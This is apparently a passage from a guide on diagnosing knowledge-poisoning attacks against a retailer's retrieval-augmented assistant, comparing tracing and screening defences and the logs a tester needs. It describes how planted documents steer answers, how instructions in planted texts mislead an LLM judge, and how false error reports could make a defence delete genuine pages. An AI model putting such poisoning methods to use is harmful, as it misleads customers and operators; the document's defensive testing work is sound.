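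Some causes do leave different traces, such as the remarks about outdated sources in answers based on the optimised documents. But Korn counted these remarks only under that attack. Without knowing how often they appear with ordinary false pages, a tester can't say how much such a remark changes the odds of that attack.

A defender of output-side testing can reply that customers don't care about the cause of a wrong answer. Someone who returns a jacket on day 60 because the assistant said "90 days" loses the same money whether the answer came from a planted page, a forgotten one or no page at all. If the purpose is to protect customers, the error rate is the right thing to measure, and a tester can measure it without finding the cause. The retailer can also act on the result the same day by correcting the answer or stopping the assistant from answering questions on that subject.

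Testing from outputs alone works well for errors that a customer would meet and a tester has thought to ask about. It works less well when the answer looks fine but something behind it has gone wrong. In Ghafouri's study, the benchmark's grader accepted all 38 runs in which the agent placed an order without first making the laboratory check it should have made.

The cause also affects whether the problem can return. Deleting a forgotten page ends the problem, but an attacker whose account still works can upload another page about a question that isn't on the tester's list.

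## What retrieval logs add

An attacker's exact copy of the old holiday offer produces the same answers as the original, but the two files have different entries in the retailer's records. If the 90-day text came from a file that a supplier's account uploaded in October, the forgotten offer is no longer a good explanation. Even without the full records, a tester can learn a good deal from the retrieved context for one suspicious answer.

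### One entry in the log

Suppose the retailer logs what the retriever passes on for each question. For "How long do I have to return a jacket?", the entry might look like this:

| Rank | Document | Similarity | First indexed | Return window in the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | upload-7731 | 0.96 | 14 October | 90 days |
| 2 | returns-policy | 0.94 | 3 March | 30 days |
| 3 | delivery-times | 0.60 | 3 March | None |

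The retriever returned one identifiable document containing the false figure, 90 days, and ranked it just above the page with the true figure. The generator received both and repeated the false one. If none of the three retrieved pieces had contained the 90-day figure, it would have come from somewhere else, such as the model, a saved conversation or a cached answer.

A system can give the attacker's answer without having received the attacker's text, as in Korn's experiment. In *Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Edemacu, Shashidhar and colleagues (2025) ran a system on GPT-4 with no planted texts in its store. By their scoring, it still gave the attacker's chosen answer to 9% of the targeted questions from HotpotQA, a public question set. A log would show that the system had retrieved no planted text.

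The dates help too. If customers first complained on 20 October, upload-7731 could be the cause, but if they first complained on 1 September, something else must have caused the early errors. Rebuilding the index may give every document a new date, so the tester should ask when upload-7731 first entered the store.

With logs for many questions, a tester can also measure separately how often the retriever returns the planted page and how often the generator then repeats its claim. In the earlier test with ten wordings, the assistant answered "90 days" 22 times out of 50. Suppose the logs show the planted page in the context for 25 of the 50 questions, including all 22. The retriever would have returned the page half the time, and the generator would have repeated its claim in 22 / 25 = 88% of those cases. The assistant would have answered "What is the deadline for sending something back?"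 correctly only because the retriever never returned the planted page for that wording.

The log has to come from the original run, because the store may have changed by the time a search is repeated. *Needle-in-RAG* (Cui and Liu, 2026) records the retrieved pieces with their identifiers, the pieces included in the prompt, the position of each piece in the prompt, the full prompt and the answer. The retrieved pieces can differ from those in the prompt if the application shortens the retriever's list before it builds the prompt.

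### Which document changed the answer

A page that contains the false claim may not be the one that changed the answer. For example, the trade terms, which also give 90 days, might have been in the same context. The most direct test is to leave one piece out of the context and ask again.

RAGuard does this for every question. (An unrelated defence from 2025 has the same name.) As Kumar, Nielson and colleagues (2026), in *RAGuard*, describe it, the software generates one answer from all the retrieved documents, then one more for each document with that document missing. Document i gets the score

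Aᵢ = (1 − sᵢ) + λ max(0, ΔHᵢ)

where sᵢ is the similarity between the answers with and without the document, ΔHᵢ is the drop in the model's uncertainty when the document is gone, and λ is 0.5. The software discards the document with the highest score and generates the final answer from the rest. With five documents, this takes six model calls for the comparisons.

On Natural Questions with 10% poisoning, removal cut the attack success rate from 10.1% to zero. The attack was weak to begin with, so this result is less impressive than it sounds. The researchers also ran each condition only once, with 33 to 190 questions open to attack. By the 3/n bound, even zero successes in 190 tries is compatible with a true rate of about 1.6%.

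Kumar and colleagues also describe cases where they expect the method to fail, and several apply to the retailer. Like the removal test described earlier, it can miss a planted page when another page contains the same false claim. The similarity measure can also miss a small change, such as a date off by one year, so it might treat "You have 30 days" and "You have 90 days" as nearly the same answer. A tester who knows what to look for can compare the numbers directly. Finally, a genuine page can get a high score if it is the only one with the relevant fact, because removing it changes the answer a lot.

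Testing only the retrieved pieces can also leave other planted pages in the store. When the engineers delete upload-7731, a second planted page that ranked just below the cut-off may take its place. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Who Taught the Lie?*, therefore search the whole knowledge base with a method called RAGOrigin. It starts from a question and a wrong answer:

1. Rank every text in the store by its similarity to the question, and divide the list into groups as large as the number of pieces the retriever normally passes on.
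2. Give the generator one group at a time, from the top, until half the groups tested have failed to reproduce the wrong answer. This usually leaves a few dozen texts to examine.
3. Give each of these texts three scores. The first is its similarity to the question. The other two measure how well a small language model can predict the question from the text, and the wrong answer from the text and question together.
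4. Put the scores on a common scale, average them and split the texts into two clusters. Report the cluster with the higher average as poisoned.

Across nine attacks and five question sets, RAGOrigin wrongly flagged at most 3% of the clean texts and missed less than 1% of the planted ones. After the researchers removed the flagged texts, the attacks succeeded at most 1% of the time. Tracing one wrong answer took about two seconds on a machine with eight data-centre GPUs and cost no more than $0.0004 in model fees. The method also worked on a store of 16.7 million texts.

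An older method, RAGForensics, uses a language model to judge which texts are poisoned. On Natural Questions and HotpotQA, it did well against attacks that induce false answers but missed 54–87% of the planted texts in four attacks that induce refusals. Zhang and colleagues attribute the misses to instructions in the planted texts, which misled the judge. A tester who pastes logged passages into an LLM judge runs the same risk.

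RAGOrigin splits the texts into two clusters and always labels one "poisoned", even if the store is clean. Zhang and colleagues propose first repeating the question without retrieval, and blaming the model if the error remains. This check recognised 97% of the errors that had occurred without an attack. But it probably wouldn't rule out poisoning in the case of the retailer's old holiday page, since the model is unlikely to give that page's exact terms without retrieving it. RAGOrigin would then correctly identify the page as the source of the error but wrongly label it poisoned.

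A tester who receives only the retrieved context also cannot run the method as designed. When the researchers limited the method to a fixed number of top-ranked texts, it missed up to 80% of the planted ones, depending on the attack. One likely reason is that planted texts can fill all five places, so the clustering has to label some of them as clean.

Zhang and colleagues also found that RAGOrigin still worked when the store had changed since the wrong answer, but the only changes they tested were added documents. If an attacker deletes the planted page and the operator then updates the index, as could happen after a fake forum discussion, RAGOrigin can no longer find the page. A log that kept the retrieved text would still contain it.

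### Which words changed the answer

Deleting the whole document sometimes discards useful text unnecessarily. Suppose someone has added "Customers may return any item within 90 days" to a long and otherwise accurate guide to caring for wool coats. The retailer would want to remove only that sentence.

Cui and Liu's method, RAGCharacter, looks for the words responsible for a wrong answer by hiding parts of the logged prompt and running the model again. It first finds the highest-ranked piece that contains the wrong answer, hides the matching words and checks whether the error disappears. If it does, the search needs only one extra model call. If not, the software hides up to five whole pieces, one at a time, and picks the one whose absence weakens the error most. It then tests up to five sentences within that piece and up to 12 shorter phrases, and narrows the best phrase in up to six steps.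 A full round takes around 30 calls, and the software allows three rounds in case several passages are responsible.

Cui and Liu tested five attacks on six models and measured the overlap between the highlighted characters and the planted ones. The average F1 score ranged from 0.86 to 0.98 on Natural Questions and from 0.69 to 0.96 on MS MARCO, a larger and noisier collection. Methods that flag whole passages scored below 0.35, as expected, since most of the text in a flagged passage may be legitimate.

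These scores cover only cases in which the answer matched a planted text. GPT-5-mini produced such answers in 3–10% of trials and declined to answer in most of the others. In 25–48% of trials on MS MARCO, the other five models gave answers that matched no planted text. The method is therefore best suited to definite, copied errors like "90 days" and helps little with a slanted recommendation.

The method also operates on a fixed prompt, whereas deleting a sentence from the real store changes the piece's vector and possibly its rank, so the retailer's engineers would still have to rebuild the index and ask the questions again. The shortest text that stops the error when hidden may not be the text an attacker added, so Cui and Liu report the two separately.

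### Screening before anyone complains

Both RAGOrigin and RAGCharacter start from an answer that someone has already reported. Two other methods screen the retrieved documents before the system answers.

TRACE, which Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*, introduced, looks for the same influential words in several documents. For each token xᵢ in a document, it calculates

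influence(xᵢ) = ‖∇ log P(y | x)‖

where y is the phrase "Yes, the answer is:" and the gradient ∇ is taken with respect to the token's vector. The result measures how strongly a small change to that vector would affect the model's probability of producing the phrase. TRACE takes the five most influential tokens in each document, ignoring punctuation, common words and words from the question. It keeps those that recur in several documents, then repeats the calculation with each surviving phrase in place of y. If influential words again recur, it raises an alarm.

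The researchers tested TRACE on PoisonedRAG, with five planted documents per question and room for five documents in the context. With balanced settings, it detected 88% of poisoned contexts and falsely flagged 13% of clean ones, averaged over three models and three question sets. A stricter setting lowered the false-alarm rate to 7.7%. The check took about one second per question on two of the models and nine seconds on the third. At its most sensitive setting, TRACE also identified at least part of the attacker's answer about 90% of the time on two of the question sets and more than 70% of the time on the third.

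If one context in 100 were poisoned, only about one alarm in 16 would be correct at the balanced setting, so Chen and colleagues recommend TRACE as a first screen. It is also a poor fit for the retailer, whose single bad page doesn't repeat its claim across several documents. The true policy might be more likely to trigger an alarm. Stating "30 days" in the FAQ, the order confirmation and the product text protects the answer, as the benchmark with enlarged collections suggested, but TRACE may raise a false alarm because those documents agree. On 17 test sets in which at least three genuine documents supported the right answer, its false-alarm rate was 39%.

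FilterRAG looks for documents that use the words of the question and answer too densely. A small language model first writes an answer from each retrieved text. The software then calculates

density = occurrences of words related to the question or answer / number of different words in the text

and discards any text that scores 0.2 or more. If a planted page uses such words 18 times and has 60 different words, its density is 0.30 and the filter removes it. A longer returns policy with 20 occurrences and 200 different words scores 0.10 and stays.

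Edemacu and colleagues tested the filter on PoisonedRAG with two planted and two clean texts per question, and passed the best two survivors to the generator. On MS MARCO with GPT-4, the attack success rate fell from 82% to 9%, while accuracy was 84%, against 85% with a clean store. The result depends heavily on the threshold:

| Density threshold | Attack success | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
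| 0.1 | 5% | 62% |
| 0.2 | 9% | 84% |
| 0.3 | 20% | 76% |
| 0.5 | 54% | 28% |

At 0.1, the filter also removes many genuine texts. A short FAQ entry that repeats the question "How long do I have to return an order?" and answers "30 days" would probably fail at the two lower thresholds, because nearly all its words relate to the question or answer. A second version, which learns from labelled examples and uses several measurements, was usually more accurate, but the researchers tested both versions only against PoisonedRAG.

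### Two meanings of "black-box"

The RAGOrigin, RAGCharacter, RAGuard and FilterRAG papers all call their methods "black-box", meaning that the methods don't need the model's weights or gradients, so an operator can use them with a commercial model. None of the four is black-box in the usual software-testing sense, which is that the tester sees only inputs and outputs.

| Method | What it needs besides the question | Access to the model |
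|---|---|---|
| FilterRAG | The retrieved texts | None, since a separate small model does the scoring |
| RAGuard | The retrieved texts | Repeated answers from altered contexts, with token probabilities |
| RAGCharacter | The logged prompt and the wrong answer | Repeated answers from altered prompts |
| RAGOrigin | The whole knowledge base and the wrong answer | Answers from chosen groups of texts |
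| TRACE | The retrieved texts | Gradients, so the operator must run an open model |

A vendor can therefore truthfully advertise "black-box poisoning detection" that its customers cannot run. A customer should ask which inputs the method needs and who can supply them. With an exported log, a tester could run FilterRAG on a laptop. If the vendor also shares the full prompt and names the model, the tester could send altered prompts to that model through its maker's API, although different settings might change the answers.

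### What a log leaves open

The log entry at the start of this section lists one page that gives 90 days and another that gives 30. The ranks and scores don't show which figure is right, so the tester still needs the terms on the receipt. A recent upload date doesn't show it either, because the retailer may have changed its policy in October and forgotten to remove the old page.

The tracing methods don't check whether an answer is true either. RAGOrigin finds the texts responsible for whatever answer someone reports as wrong, and Zhang and colleagues warn that an attacker could exploit this with a false report. If an attacker reported the correct answer "30 days" as an error, RAGOrigin would probably flag the genuine returns policy, and a retailer that automatically deletes flagged pages would remove it. Zhang and colleagues recommend that a person review the findings before anything is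 deleted.

A log of retrieved documents also doesn't show why a document is missing. If the true returns page isn't among the three pieces, someone may have deleted it, a permission filter may have excluded it, or it may have ranked fourth. To find out, the tester needs to see a longer list of results or search the store for that page.

### What to ask for first

A vendor may refuse to open its whole system but agree to a narrow request about a few flagged answers. These requests run from the easiest to grant to the hardest:

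1. Ask for the identifiers, ranks, scores and text of the pieces that went into the prompt for each flagged answer. This shows whether the false claim was in the context or came from somewhere else. If the vendor won't share the text, an engineer can at least report which pieces contain "90 days".
2. For each document with the false claim, ask when it first entered the store, when it last changed and what kind of account added it. This usually separates a planted page from a stale one, although an upload through an employee's stolen account would look ordinary.
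3. Ask who may read the document and whether that setting has changed. If the 90 days came from genuine trade terms, the answer shows whether the retriever ignored a restriction or someone removed it.
4. Ask the vendor to rerun the flagged questions several times with the suspect piece left out of the prompt. This helps show whether the document caused the error or was merely present.
5. Ask for a staging copy, a separate test version of the system with its own copy of the store. The tester can use it to remove pages, rebuild the index and look for further copies of the false claim. This shows whether the problem ends with one document.

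Confidentiality is a weak objection to the first request if the questions came from the tester's own account, because the retrieved context should then contain only documents that the account may read. Any other document in it is a leak. The objection is much stronger for the staging copy, which may include every customer's files, but the vendor's engineers can run those tests and share the results.

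If the vendor keeps no retrieval logs, the tester should ask it to start before the next round of questions, because nobody can reliably use the current knowledge base to reconstruct the context retrieved for earlier questions.
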